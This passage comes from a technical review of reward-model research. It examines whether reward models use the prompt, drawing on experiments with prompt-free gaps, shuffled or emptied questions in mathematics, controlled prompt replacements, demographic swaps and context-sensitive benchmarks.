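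Exact weights would often have this effect. For responses from a language model whose parameters are available, Mao and colleagues propose weighting each prompt by the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in both responses. Suppose each response has 100 tokens, and each token is on average only 10% more likely under the original prompt than under another one. The original prompt then gets $1.1^{200}$ times as much weight, or about 190 million times.

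For other datasets, where nobody can calculate these probabilities, they use a fixed approximation that gives the original prompt a weight $p$ and splits the remaining $1-p$ equally among the other $K-1$ sampled prompts. The table shows the effect of this weighting on a reward model that relies entirely on the prompt, whose reward gap is 2.0 under the original prompt and zero under every other.

| Weight on the original prompt | Prompt-free gap | Prompt-related gap |
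|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.84 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.84 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 |

The same scores can thus make a model look almost free of prompt-independent preferences or almost wholly governed by them. Mao and colleagues call the case $p=1$ a "pessimistic" estimate in an appendix. They reason that when a preference rests on a single prompt and no other prompt can confirm that it depends on the question, it is safer to assume that it doesn't. That may be a reasonable precaution in training, but it makes the prompt-free gap an unreliable measurement. They do not report the values of $p$ and $K$ they used, but $p$ must have been below 1 because the prompt-related gaps they report grow during training.

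The additive split is also an approximation, and Mao and colleagues tested what happens when it fails. They built an artificial reward that multiplied a response's relative length by a score for how well it suited the prompt, with random noise. Their method could not recover the two factors, but most pairs whose chosen response was shorter still received low prompt-free gaps. The training method only needs the estimates to put pairs in a useful order, which they can do even when their sizes are wrong.

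### Training on pairs with small prompt-free gaps

The training method keeps the usual loss but changes which pairs the model learns from at each step. For each sampled pair, it calculates the prompt-free gap, which is the chosen response's prompt-free reward minus the rejected response's. The model trains on pairs whose gap is below a threshold. The other pairs return to the pool and can be reconsidered a limited number of times. The threshold is a running average over recent steps, because the size of the gaps changes as the model learns.

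A negative prompt-free gap means the model has a general preference for the response that annotators rejected, and training on that pair helps correct it. A large positive gap means the model can already pick the chosen response without the prompt, so more training might only strengthen that tendency. But the method will sometimes skip a pair the model could have learned from. For example, it skips a pair with a prompt-free gap of 3.0 and a prompt-related gap of −2.5, even though the model scores the responses' fit to the prompt incorrectly.

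Mao and colleagues first tried this on two altered versions of SHP, a public preference dataset drawn from Reddit, starting from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In the length-biased version, the chosen response was longer in 80% of pairs. Under ordinary training, the prompt-free gap rose quickly for pairs whose chosen response was longer and fell for pairs where it was shorter, as one would expect if the model were learning to prefer longer responses regardless of the prompt. With the selective method, both groups ended up with mostly positive prompt-related gaps and prompt-free gaps near zero.

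In the adversarial-prompt version, they copied pairs from a random half of the data, reversed the labels and added a length instruction to the prompt. If the original chosen response was longer, they added "Give a response that is as short as possible" to the end of the prompt, and the shorter response became the correct choice. Otherwise, they added an instruction to give the longest possible response. The same two responses appeared with opposite labels, so the model had to use the prompt to pick the correct one each time.

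| Accuracy on RewardBench (%) | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-biased data, ordinary training | 78.0 | 29.8 | 36.4 | 58.2 | 50.6 |
| Length-biased data, selective training | 86.8 | 31.1 | 45.1 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| Adversarial-prompt data, ordinary training | 80.7 | 28.5 | 40.2 | 36.5 | 46.4 |
| Adversarial-prompt data, selective training | 84.3 | 30.9 | 43.2 | 46.7 | 51.6 |
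| Original data only, ordinary training | 84.9 | 31.3 | 42.8 | 49.0 | 52.0 |

Selective training improved the average by about five points on both datasets, with standard deviations of about one point over three runs. On Chat Hard and Safety, however, every model in the table still scored well below the 50% expected from guessing, so each consistently favoured the wrong kind of response.

Part of the gain on the length-biased data may come from rebalancing. Pairs whose chosen response was shorter had low prompt-free gaps, so the method selected more of them and made the training data more balanced. In this experiment, Mao and colleagues compare their method only with ordinary training. Comparing it with a model trained on equal numbers of pairs with shorter and longer chosen responses would test whether the prompt-free gap helps beyond rebalancing.

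With ordinary training on the adversarial prompts, the reward model developed a strong prompt-free preference for the responses that annotators had originally rejected. This is surprising at first, because conflicting labels for the same responses should push the model to use the prompt. Mao and colleagues explain that the added pairs are easier to learn than the original ones because they depend only on length. Their method favoured the original pairs, and its average came within half a point of training on original data alone. It may have succeeded largely by giving the added pairs less influence. Accuracy on both versions of each held-out pair would show whether the model had learned to follow the instruction.

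This dataset also shows a limit of the fixed weights. Each copied response pair has two plausible prompts, one with the length instruction and one without, and they should get similar weight. The approximation instead gives $p$ to the prompt that came with the pair and treats the other, if sampled, like any unrelated prompt.

### Results on ordinary preference data

The main experiments used 300,000 pairs from the public RLHFlow collection and, separately, the unaltered SHP data. Mao and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training and with RRM, which adds mismatched prompts and responses to the training data.

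| Average accuracy on RewardBench | Ordinary training | RRM | Selective training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, RLHFlow data | 72% | 77% | 82% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, RLHFlow data | 66% | 70% | 75% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SHP data | 63% | 67% | 72% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, SHP data | 55% | 58% | 64% |

The gains over ordinary training were nine or ten points in all four comparisons, much larger than the variation between runs. With Llama and the RLHFlow data, accuracy rose from 67% to 81% on safety and from 78% to 89% on reasoning.

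The ordinary baseline looks weak, however. Dorka lists a score of 83.6 for FsfairX, a Llama-3 reward model of the same size trained with the standard Bradley-Terry loss, which is slightly higher than the 82% from selective training. FsfairX may have had more data or better settings, so the comparison doesn't refute the method, but selective training might not gain ten points over a well-tuned baseline.

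Mao and colleagues also used the SHP-trained Llama reward models to improve a language model. In one experiment, the reward model picked the best of 4 or 32 responses. In another, it picked the best and worst responses to each prompt, and they then trained the language model on these pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO). AlpacaEval 2 measures the percentage of comparisons the resulting responses win, with and without a statistical adjustment for length.

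| Win rate, adjusted for length / as measured | Ordinary training | RRM | Selective training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 30.5 / 38.8 | 39.5 / 40.9 | 40.6 / 42.3 |
| Best of 4 | 33.2 / 42.5 | 35.3 / 38.4 | 38.5 / 45.0 |
| Best of 32 | 35.8 / 45.1 | 41.1 / 44.9 | 44.7 / 48.3 |

Adjusting for length lowers the win rate by 8 to 9 points with ordinary reward models, so a large part of their measured success came with longer responses. With selective training, the adjustment lowers the win rate by 1.7 points after DPO, 6.5 for the best of 4 and 3.6 for the best of 32. These smaller drops are indirect evidence that selective training weakened a preference for length on ordinary data. RRM reduced the difference between raw and adjusted win rates about as much or more, and after DPO the two methods' adjusted win rates are too close to show which is better.

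None of these benchmarks measures whether the new reward models depend more on the prompt. Rescoring held-out pairs under random prompts, as Mao and colleagues did for QRM, would have tested that directly.

### Prejudice or general quality

Mao and colleagues interpret a prompt-free gap far from zero as "strong prejudice" about the responses. Length bias would produce such a gap, but so would a sound judgement that holds for many prompts. If one response gives a dangerous drug dose and the other gives the correct dose, a good reward model should have a large prompt-free gap, and forcing the gap towards zero would make the model worse.

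Length partly fits both interpretations. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* points out that people usually prefer detailed responses, which tend to be longer.

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) show why closeness to the prompt can't replace general quality as the standard. They trained a small network to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the response alone. A more accurate reconstruction is supposed to mean that the response better reflects what the user asked. On 300 preference pairs covering helpfulness, mathematics and safety, they compared each chosen response with a version that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten in a different style without changing the facts. The reconstruction from the original was more accurate 87.7% of the time. But when they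 compared chosen responses with rejected ones, the reconstruction from the chosen response was more accurate only about half the time, no better than guessing.

Two responses to the same question usually both make clear what the question was, so this score can't be used to determine which one answers it better. For example, a wrong solution to an equation identifies the equation as well as a correct one does. Lu and colleagues also note that a safe refusal can look off topic beside a harmful response that does what the user asked. They switch off their correction when the score conflicts too strongly with the human label.

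The training method of Mao and colleagues can work even if it sometimes mistakes quality for prejudice. It only postpones pairs with large prompt-free gaps, and the model has usually already learned to pick the right response in the pairs it postpones. Little is lost, then, if the gap reflects real quality. But better benchmark results don't show that the gaps were prejudice, because postponing these pairs might help simply by leaving more training for difficult ones. Comparing the method with selection by the total reward gap would test this. The two methods are the same when $p=1$.

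A prompt-free preference causes mistakes when different prompts call for different responses. *RMGAP* (2026) creates such cases by taking sets of four responses in different styles and having a language model write a prompt to suit each one. In one set, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery matches a request for a precise legal definition, while a casual, wordy version matches a request to explain the term to teenagers at a community workshop. A reward model with only prompt-free preferences would rank the four responses in the same order every time. It would put the right response first for one prompt in four, and would prefer it in half of all comparisons with another response. Three reward models from the Skywork family average between 65% and 70%, above both figures, so their rankings do change when the prompt calls for a different style, though they still make many mistakes.

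## Removing and shuffling the question in mathematics

Researchers can also run these tests on mathematical solutions, where they can check whether an answer is correct without asking what people prefer. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, removed, swapped and altered the questions given to reward models that judge such solutions. The models picked good solutions almost as well without the question, but most lost this ability when given the wrong question. Xu and colleagues propose that the models can do without the prompt because they judge solutions by their consistency, and do not attribute the result to length.

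### Reward models that estimate correctness

The reward models here predict the probability that a solution is correct. Each training example has a question $x$, one solution $y$ and a label $z$, which is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one. The score $r(x,y)$ lies between 0 and 1, and the usual loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_i\big[z_i\log r(x_i,y_i)+(1-z_i)\log\big(1-r(x_i,y_i)\big)\big].$$

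A score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss if the solution is correct and 2.30 if it is wrong. This loss does not compare pairs of solutions, so $a(x)$, the part of the score that depends only on the question, does not cancel. Solutions to hard questions are more often wrong, so a model can reduce its loss by giving all of them lower scores. Removing the question may therefore shift the scores of all its solutions without changing their order.

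Xu and colleagues tested four reward models. Two came from Skywork and have 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The other two came from the RLHFlow project and are built on Llama-3.1-8B. One of the RLHFlow models is an outcome reward model, which gives one score to the whole solution. The other three models are process reward models, which score each step. For these, Xu and colleagues used the score of the last step.

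All four models date from early 2025 or before. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) reports that the dominant way to train language models in mathematics has since become checking their final answers automatically, which needs no human annotation. Researchers still develop process reward models, though, and *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) presents one.

The questions came from five datasets, ranging from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to olympiad problems (OlympiadBench). Xu and colleagues had a small Qwen mathematics model write 32 solutions to each question, then rescored the solutions after making one of six changes.

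| Change | What the reward model received |
|---|---|
| Question removed | The full solution alone |
| Questions shuffled | The full solution with a question from another problem |
| Numbers altered | The full solution with random numbers in its question |
| First half cut | The question and the later steps |
| Last half cut | The question and the earlier steps |
| All steps cut | The question and the final answer |

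### Changes in score

The first measure was the absolute difference between a solution's original score and its new one. Removing the question generally changed scores the least. Shuffling the questions changed them more, and altering the numbers changed them the most, especially on GSM8K. Of the four changes that only removed text, cutting all the steps had the largest effect. These results come from the smaller Skywork model, and the paper shows them as graphs without averages.

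An absolute difference doesn't show whether a score moved in the right direction. Suppose a question has Maya buy 6 notebooks at 4 dollars each and pay with 50 dollars, and a solution correctly gives her change as 26 dollars. Changing 6 to 9 in the question makes the solution wrong, so its score should fall. A drop from 0.9 to 0.1 would count as a large disturbance, but a good reward model should produce it. The large changes after altering the numbers are therefore evidence that the model compares the solution with the question.

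A few wrong numbers disturbed the scores more than an unrelated question did. One reason may be that language models often misuse a number when they solve a problem, so the training data would include many such solutions labeled "incorrect". Solutions to a different problem are probably much rarer.

The effect of cutting all the steps is also hard to interpret, because a reward model would have to solve the problem itself to judge a bare final answer. A model that was good at checking steps but poor at solving problems would give very different scores once the steps were gone.

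### Ranking solutions and picking the best

The second measure was rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the solutions in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model generated between 4 and 32 solutions to each question in two of the datasets, and the smaller Skywork model ranked them. Xu and colleagues found that removing the question changed the ranking less than shuffling the questions or cutting the first half of the steps.

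The third measure, which matters most in practice, is how often the highest-scoring of $N$ solutions is correct. The table gives average accuracy over four datasets, with $N=16$ for the Skywork models and $N=8$ for the others.

| Average accuracy (%) | No selection | Original question | Question removed | Questions shuffled | First half cut | Last half cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 | 65.5 | 64.6 |
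| Skywork 7B | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.5 | 66.4 | 65.5 |
| RLHFlow outcome model | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 | 32.2 | 32.6 |
| RLHFlow process model | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 | 30.8 | 29.7 |

For Skywork 7B, the averages for shuffled questions and for the last half cut are recalculated from the four datasets' results, because the printed averages of 64.7 and 64.5 do not match them.

With the smaller Skywork model, choosing the best of 16 solutions raised accuracy by only 2.1 points. Removing the question lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, about a sixth of that gain. The Qwen model that wrote the solutions already answered 95.7% of GSM8K questions correctly without selection, so a reward model could do little to raise or lower accuracy.

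The loss of 0.4 points could also be chance. Removing the question raised accuracy on two datasets and lowered it on the other two, and the paper reports no repeated runs. Minerva Math contributed most to the loss. Its percentages are consistent with a set of 272 problems, which would make its drop four problems.

The RLHFlow models give a clearer result because they chose among solutions from a much weaker language model, Llama-3.2-1B. Without the question, the outcome model lost 3.0 of its 10.4 points of benefit, and the process model lost about a quarter of its 8.2 points. On GSM8K, the outcome model's accuracy fell from 74.7% to 68.6%, too large a drop to be chance on more than a thousand problems. Xu and colleagues call the loss minor, which describes the Skywork models better than the RLHFlow models, though both RLHFlow models kept most of their benefit.

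With shuffled questions, three of the four models did no better, or hardly any better, than no selection. A perfect reward model would do the same. Every solution is wrong for an unrelated question, so it would score them all near zero and could not distinguish between them. The result therefore suggests that these three models' scores depend on the question.

The smaller Skywork model is the exception, since it kept about half its benefit with shuffled questions and lost more when the last half of the steps was missing. Xu and colleagues nevertheless write that shuffling did the most damage to both Skywork models. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, found a similar difference between models. Skywork 7B's scores fell sharply for solutions with mismatched questions, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's scores hardly changed.

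Xu and colleagues do not specify whether all the solutions to one question were paired with the same wrong question. If each was paired with a different one, differences in $a(x)$ would have disrupted the ranking even if the model's scores did not depend on whether the solution matched the question. They also publish no ranking or selection results for questions with altered numbers.

### Taking information away and adding a contradiction

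Removing a question and replacing it with a wrong one are different interventions. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, draw the same distinction for experiments that disable part of a neural network by overwriting its value. They call the loss of the original information "deletion". They use "spoofing" for cases where the new value misleads the network, either by making it treat the input as a different one or by creating a conflict unlike anything in its training.

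Spoofing can do more damage than the loss of information about the input. In one experiment on the language model GPT-2-small, Li and Janson replaced a component's value either with its value from a random other input or with the least harmful constant. For the median component, the constant did only 17.7% as much damage as the random value. Neither replacement carried information about the original input, so they attribute the rest of the random value's damage to spoofing.

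Swapping the prompt is like replacing an input with a random value, and emptying it is like replacing the input with a constant, though not necessarily the least harmful one. Researchers could better estimate how much a reward model depends on the information in the prompt by scoring the same responses under many neutral placeholders and using the one that changes the scores least. Altering only the numbers differs from both methods because it keeps the topic and wording but contradicts the solution on specific points.

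A model that makes the same choices when the prompt is empty can make them without the question. If it also makes the same choices when the prompt is swapped, it does so even though the question contradicts the responses, which is stronger evidence that it relies little on the question when it ranks them. The six preference models that Cai and colleagues tested kept most of their choices in both cases.

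The difference in training may explain part of the contrast with mathematics. A preference model can give two off-topic responses lower scores and still keep their order, but training only on the labels "correct" and "incorrect" doesn't teach a model to rank one wrong solution above another.

### Recovering the question from the solution

Removing the question doesn't always remove the information in it. For example, almost anyone could work out the question from the solution "Six notebooks at 4 dollars each cost 24 dollars, so Maya gets 26 dollars back from 50."

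Language models can also reconstruct a problem from its solution. *RCOT* (2023) uses this to find mistakes by having a language model compare the reconstructed problem with the original. In one example, the reconstructed problem has Lana putting 72 nickels into piles of 5, while the original has piles of 8. The model recovered nearly the whole question from the solution, but the mistake shows up only when the original is available.

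A list of possible answers can reveal part of the question. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four language models multiple-choice tests without the questions. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, the model scored higher than it would have by always picking the most common answer. The researchers then had the models guess the missing question and answer their own guess. They examined 43 cases on a science test in which LLaMA-2 had written an answerable question and picked the correct choice. In 42% of these cases, its question meant the same as the original.

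The guessed questions were also more useful than random ones in 11 of the 12 combinations, so the models were not simply ignoring the question they received. But Balepur and colleagues conclude that guessing the question cannot fully explain the models' success without it. A worked solution usually reveals far more about the question than four short answers do, though not always enough to identify it. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), who train a model to reconstruct prompts from responses in *PTP*, note that many prompts can lead to similar responses.

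If $\hat{x}(y)$ is the question that a reward model infers from solution $y$, its score without the question could be close to

$$r(\varnothing,y)\approx r\big(\hat{x}(y),y\big),$$

where $\varnothing$ stands for the missing question. The score would depend only on the solution, so it would look like part of $b$. Yet the model would be judging how well the solution answers a question. Stable scores after removing the question therefore don't show that the model ignores questions when it has them.

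This explanation could be tested. If it is right, removing the question should do little harm when the mistake is visible in the solution itself, such as 50 minus 24 making 36. It should do much more harm when the mistake is visible only by comparison with the question, such as counting 6 notebooks when there are 9 in the question. Xu and colleagues did not sort the wrong solutions this way. The RLHFlow models' larger losses might mean that Llama-3.2-1B misread questions more often than the Qwen model did, but the published results are not enough to confirm this.

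### Consistency and correctness

Xu and colleagues claim that these models can work without the question and, more strongly, that they check whether a solution is consistent and not whether it is correct. Their own selection results count against a strict version of the second claim. With the original questions, selecting solutions with the RLHFlow outcome model raised accuracy from 24.8% to 35.2%, so its scores must carry a good deal of information about correctness.

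Consistency and correctness also overlap, because a solution that uses the numbers in the question, makes no mistakes in its steps and answers what was asked is correct. To separate the two, researchers need solutions that look coherent but contain a mistake in a known place. Xu and colleagues changed the questions and cut the solutions, but did not add mistakes to otherwise coherent solutions.

*ProcessBench* (2024) comes closer, because it tests whether models can find the first wrong step in a solution. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with a mistake and accuracy on solutions without one, so a model cannot do well by approving or rejecting everything. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) lists average scores for three of the four reward models: 42.1 for Skywork 7B, 36.4 for Skywork 1.5B and 26.6 for the RLHFlow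 process model. Skywork 7B scores 70.8 on solutions to school mathematics problems from GSM8K but only 21.0 on the hardest set, which contains olympiad problems.

However, the order of the models depends on the test. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) gives Skywork 7B an overall score of 36.2 and the RLHFlow process model 54.2 on PRMBench, another benchmark for errors in reasoning steps.

More recent evidence suggests that models often miss flawed reasoning when the final answer is right. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) built 1,001 such examples by shuffling the steps of a solution, deleting an essential step, replacing the argument with a circular one, or removing a necessary fact from the question. They asked nine reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, to grade the solutions. GPT-5 recognised 51.6% as flawed,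 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, recognised 83.4%. When the final answer was also wrong, every model caught at least 97.4%.

The reasoning models often accepted solutions with missing or out-of-order steps, apparently because they had solved the problem themselves and got the same answer. A model that mainly checked consistency should detect these flaws. Sun and colleagues report similar failures in process reward models. These graders seem to have relied too much on a correct final answer, which is nearly the opposite of preferring consistency to correctness.

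## Newer tests with controlled changes to the prompt

An unrelated question differs from the original in its topic, wording, length and request, so researchers can't tell from a single swap which of these a reward model reacts to. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) separates them by replacing each prompt in several ways. The score of nearly every response fell sharply under the wrong prompt. This is compatible with the high agreement rates that Cai and colleagues found, because a reward model can lower the scores of both responses in a pair and still prefer the same one. To test whether the prompt changes which response the model prefers, researchers need prompts that call for different responses, as in the benchmark *RMGAP*.

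### Replacing the prompt in several ways

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski are mainly interested in data selection. Developers often score a large pool of responses to many prompts and keep, say, the top 30%, which requires comparing scores across prompts. The two researchers rescored 1,038 responses to 519 prompts from HelpSteer2, a public dataset with human ratings, using six reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one with 0.6 billion.

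The table gives the range over the seven models. Score drops are in standard deviations of each model's scores under the original prompts.

| Replacement | What it tests | Average drop in score | Original prompt scored highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four random prompts | An unrelated question | 1.09 to 3.65 | 88% to 99% |
| Four prompts with the most similar words | Shared vocabulary | 1.19 to 3.38 | 90% to 98% |
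| Four prompts closest in meaning | Shared subject | 1.16 to 3.31 | 88% to 98% |
| Four random prompts of similar length | Prompt length | 1.06 to 3.65 | 88% to 99% |
| Three related tasks | A different request on a related subject | 1.08 to 2.55 | 94% to 97% |
| Three paraphrases | Wording alone | 0.12 to 0.23, up or down | not reported |

Matching the length of the prompts made almost no difference, so a change in prompt length doesn't explain the drop. Choosing the most similar prompts made only a small difference, perhaps because the nearest of about 500 varied prompts is often still a very different question. The related tasks, which the language model Qwen3-8B wrote for each prompt, are a stricter control. In every reward model, they still caused a drop at least half as large as random prompts did, so the scores depend on what the prompt asks for as well as on its subject.

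The paraphrases add a control that Cai and colleagues' experiment lacked, since they change a prompt's wording but keep its meaning. Replacing the prompt with a random one lowered scores by 8 to 28 times as much as a paraphrase typically moved them, so very little of the drop comes from the change in wording.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also replaced the original prompt with a narrower question, a broader question or one from another domain, using smaller sets of 170 to 199 prompts. Responses scored higher with the original prompt than with the narrower question in 69% to 79% of cases, the broader question in 90% to 95% and the question from another domain in 97% to 99%. This order makes sense because a full answer usually covers a narrower question too but leaves part of a broader one unanswered.

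A formatting mistake in the test can make a reward model look as if it hardly uses the prompt. Many reward models compute the score at the final token, which is normally a marker that ends the response. Leaving out that marker shrank the drop under random prompts from 3.16 to 0.51 standard deviations for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and from 3.25 to 0.28 for URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B.

The researchers also replaced every prompt with the same generic text, using "Please respond.", "Write something." or an empty prompt. Cai and colleagues had instead used the words "empty prompt". In the six larger models, differences between the original questions still accounted for 44% to 59% of the variation in scores, so responses to some questions scored higher than responses to others even when the question was missing. This is a reason for caution about Cai and colleagues' empty-prompt plots, which compare length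 and score across responses to different questions.

### What the fixed reply controls for

These tests compare one response under different prompts, so $b$ cancels, as it does in response-conditioned training, and a preference for long or well-written responses can't produce the drop. The part of the score that depends only on the prompt, $a$, could make one particular prompt score higher than another, but there is no reason for it to be higher on average for original prompts than for random ones. If $c$, the fit between prompt and response, were zero, the original prompt would come first among five in about 20% of cases. The observed 88% to 99% must therefore come from $c$.

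As a control, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every response with "Thank you for your question. I will do my best to help." The original prompt then scored higher than all four random prompts in 19% to 21% of cases. The design guaranteed this result, because with identical responses the original is one of five prompts from the same collection, each equally likely to score highest. The control confirms that the procedure works but adds no evidence about the reward models.

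The fixed-reply control is useful for the related tasks because a reward model might score the dataset's own prompts higher than prompts written by Qwen3-8B, whatever the response. With the fixed reply, five models ranked the original prompt first about 25% of the time, as expected by chance. The other two did so in 43% and 47% of cases, so part of their drop under related tasks is unrelated to the response.

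### Lower scores, same choice

Suppose two responses score 5 and 4 under their own prompt and −3 and −4 under a wrong one. Both scores drop by 8 points, but the first response is still one point ahead, so the pair counts as agreement.

Score sensitivity is how much a response's score changes with the prompt, and choice sensitivity is how often the preferred response changes. Write $m(y)=r(x,y)-r(x',y)$ for the points that a response loses under the wrong prompt $x'$. The reward gap between $y_1$ and $y_2$ then becomes

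$$\Delta r(x')=\Delta r(x)-\big[m(y_1)-m(y_2)\big].$$

Only the difference between the two losses affects the gap. In the example, the choice would reverse if the first response lost 9.5 points and the second lost 8, leaving them at −4.5 and −4.

Which kind of sensitivity matters depends on how developers use the scores. If they filter a dataset that contains mismatched prompts and responses, a large drop in score helps remove the mismatches, even if the drop is the same for every response. A drop that is the same for every response has no effect when they pick the best of several responses to one prompt, or when they use GRPO, which also compares responses to the same prompt.

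Ordinary training can make a reward model score responses much lower under random prompts, even though the training data contains no mismatched prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small Qwen3 models on 6,667 preference pairs with the standard Bradley-Terry loss. Random prompts lowered scores by an average of 1.88 standard deviations for the model with 0.6 billion parameters and 2.00 for the one with 1.7 billion. The models scored 91% and 95% of responses, respectively, highest under their original prompts. Cai and colleagues trained their models on far fewer pairs, but those models may also have scored responses lower under swapped prompts.

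Modrzejewski and Radzikowski do not report agreement rates for their replaced prompts, but they did measure how strongly differences in a model's scores followed differences in human ratings among responses to the same prompt. They used 378 prompts from HelpSteer, an earlier dataset, with four rated responses each. Under the original prompts, a response rated one standard deviation higher scored 0.34 to 0.54 standard deviations higher, depending on the model.

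| Reward model | Original prompt | Generic prompt | Random prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 0.39 | −0.02 | −0.15 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 0.34 | −0.13 | −0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 0.41 | −0.19 | −0.17 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B-v1 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

Under random prompts, three of the six models tended to give higher scores to the responses that people had rated lower. One possible reason is that when the question is wrong, a specific, helpful answer is more obviously off topic than a vague answer. But a generic prompt, which doesn't conflict with any answer, also weakened or reversed the relation between scores and human ratings in every model.

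These figures can't be converted directly into an agreement rate, but changes this large probably mean that many choices changed too. By contrast, accuracy barely changed when Cai and colleagues replaced the prompt, though their weaker models had less accuracy to lose. The large changes are also hard to reconcile with the stable reward gaps that Mao and colleagues found in QRM, although they measured those gaps on pairs from QRM's training data.

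The effect of replacing the prompt also depends on the dataset. On HelpSteer2, it again weakened the relation between scores and ratings, but the relation stayed positive in all six models. The two datasets differ in who rated the responses, how they rated them and where the responses came from, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski can't tell which of these differences explains the different results.

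Length explains little of how these models scored the HelpSteer responses under the original prompts. Adjusting the scores for the logarithm of response length removed at most 12% of their variation among responses to the same prompt. The models could still have a length bias, since even a small effect can decide which of two responses with similar scores ranks higher.

### How often retrained models agree

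An agreement rate of 89% is easier to interpret alongside the agreement between two copies of a reward model that both see the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski lost the weights of some reward models with 1.7 billion parameters and retrained them with the same settings. The new copies ranked 81% to 85% of pairs of responses to the same prompt in the same order as the originals.

Cai and colleagues found that a reward model ranked 88% to 92% of pairs the same way when they emptied the prompt, and 85% to 90% when they swapped it for another. Retraining a model might change at least as many choices as removing the question did, because many pairs have close scores and almost any disturbance will reorder some of them.

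This comparison is only rough. The retrained models learned to predict human ratings with a regression loss rather than the Bradley-Terry loss, and the researchers compared them on HelpSteer responses rather than OpenAssistant replies. Some HelpSteer pairs also had equal human ratings, which probably made them harder to order consistently. Retraining Cai and colleagues' own models and testing the copies on the same 368 pairs would give a better comparison.

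Other experiments confirm that retraining a reward model changes its scores. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) describes ten reward models trained under identical conditions, with scores on a scale from 1 to 20. Their scores for the same accepted response typically had a standard deviation of about 2. Part of that spread could be a constant difference between models, which would not affect which response each model scores higher.

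*Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that reward models that are about equally accurate on ordinary test data can choose quite different responses. Two of its models that started from different pretraining runs picked a different best response out of 16 more than half the time. This figure isn't comparable to the 81% to 85%, because agreeing on one response out of 16 is much harder than agreeing on the order of two.

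### Changing one demographic detail

Some changes to a prompt should not affect a response's score. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) changed only the race or gender of a person in prompts where it was irrelevant to the task. They then used Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B to score the same responses under both versions of the prompt.

The same response scored 0.24 points higher on average when the prompt described a white person rather than a black person, and also when it described a man rather than a woman. The size of this shift depended on which version of the prompt the response was written for, so it could change which response the reward model prefers, whereas a uniform shift could not. When the prompt changed from the black version to the white version, responses written for the white version gained 0.33 points and responses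 written for the black version gained 0.15.

Demir and colleagues divide the effect into a constant shift of about 0.24 and a bonus that a response gets under the prompt it was written for. The bonus is 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. If two responses, one written for each version of a prompt, would otherwise score the same, the race bonus gives the matching response about a 52% chance of being preferred under the Bradley-Terry formula. Changing the person's race would therefore reverse the choice only in very close pairs. Reinforcement learning can still exploit a small, systematic bonus over many training steps, and Demir and colleagues found that ordinary GRPO training made a language model's responses differ more between demographic groups.

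### Prompts that change the right choice

A more demanding test than an empty or unrelated prompt uses two sensible prompts for which different responses are right.

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) introduced a dataset of this kind, with over 20,000 examples generated by GPT-4 Turbo. Each example adds a context to a prompt, and each context is paired with another that reverses which of two responses is better. A model that ignores the context makes the same choice both times, so it is right exactly half the time.

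*Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) applies a similar idea to reward models that adapt to individual users. The model receives examples of a user's earlier preferences before it chooses between two new responses. The researchers reverse those preferences, check that the reversal implies the opposite choice, and count how often a model that first chose correctly changes its answer. A high rate of change is desirable in this test, although it would be a sign of instability under an irrelevant prompt.

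*RMGAP* extends the design to sets of four responses in different styles, with a prompt to suit each response. It contains 1,097 sets covering chat, writing, reasoning and safety. Seven language models wrote the responses, which vary in formality, conciseness, technical detail, objectivity and structure. A language model wrote each prompt after seeing all four responses in the set. Each prompt has two paraphrases, so a set has 12 prompts.

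For each prompt, the benchmark compares the matching response with the other three, and the reward model gets a comparison right only if it scores the matching response strictly higher. A model that ignores the prompt ranks the four responses the same way each time, so it gets three, two, one and no comparisons right across the four prompts, which gives the 50% mentioned earlier. It picks the best of the four responses 25% of the time.

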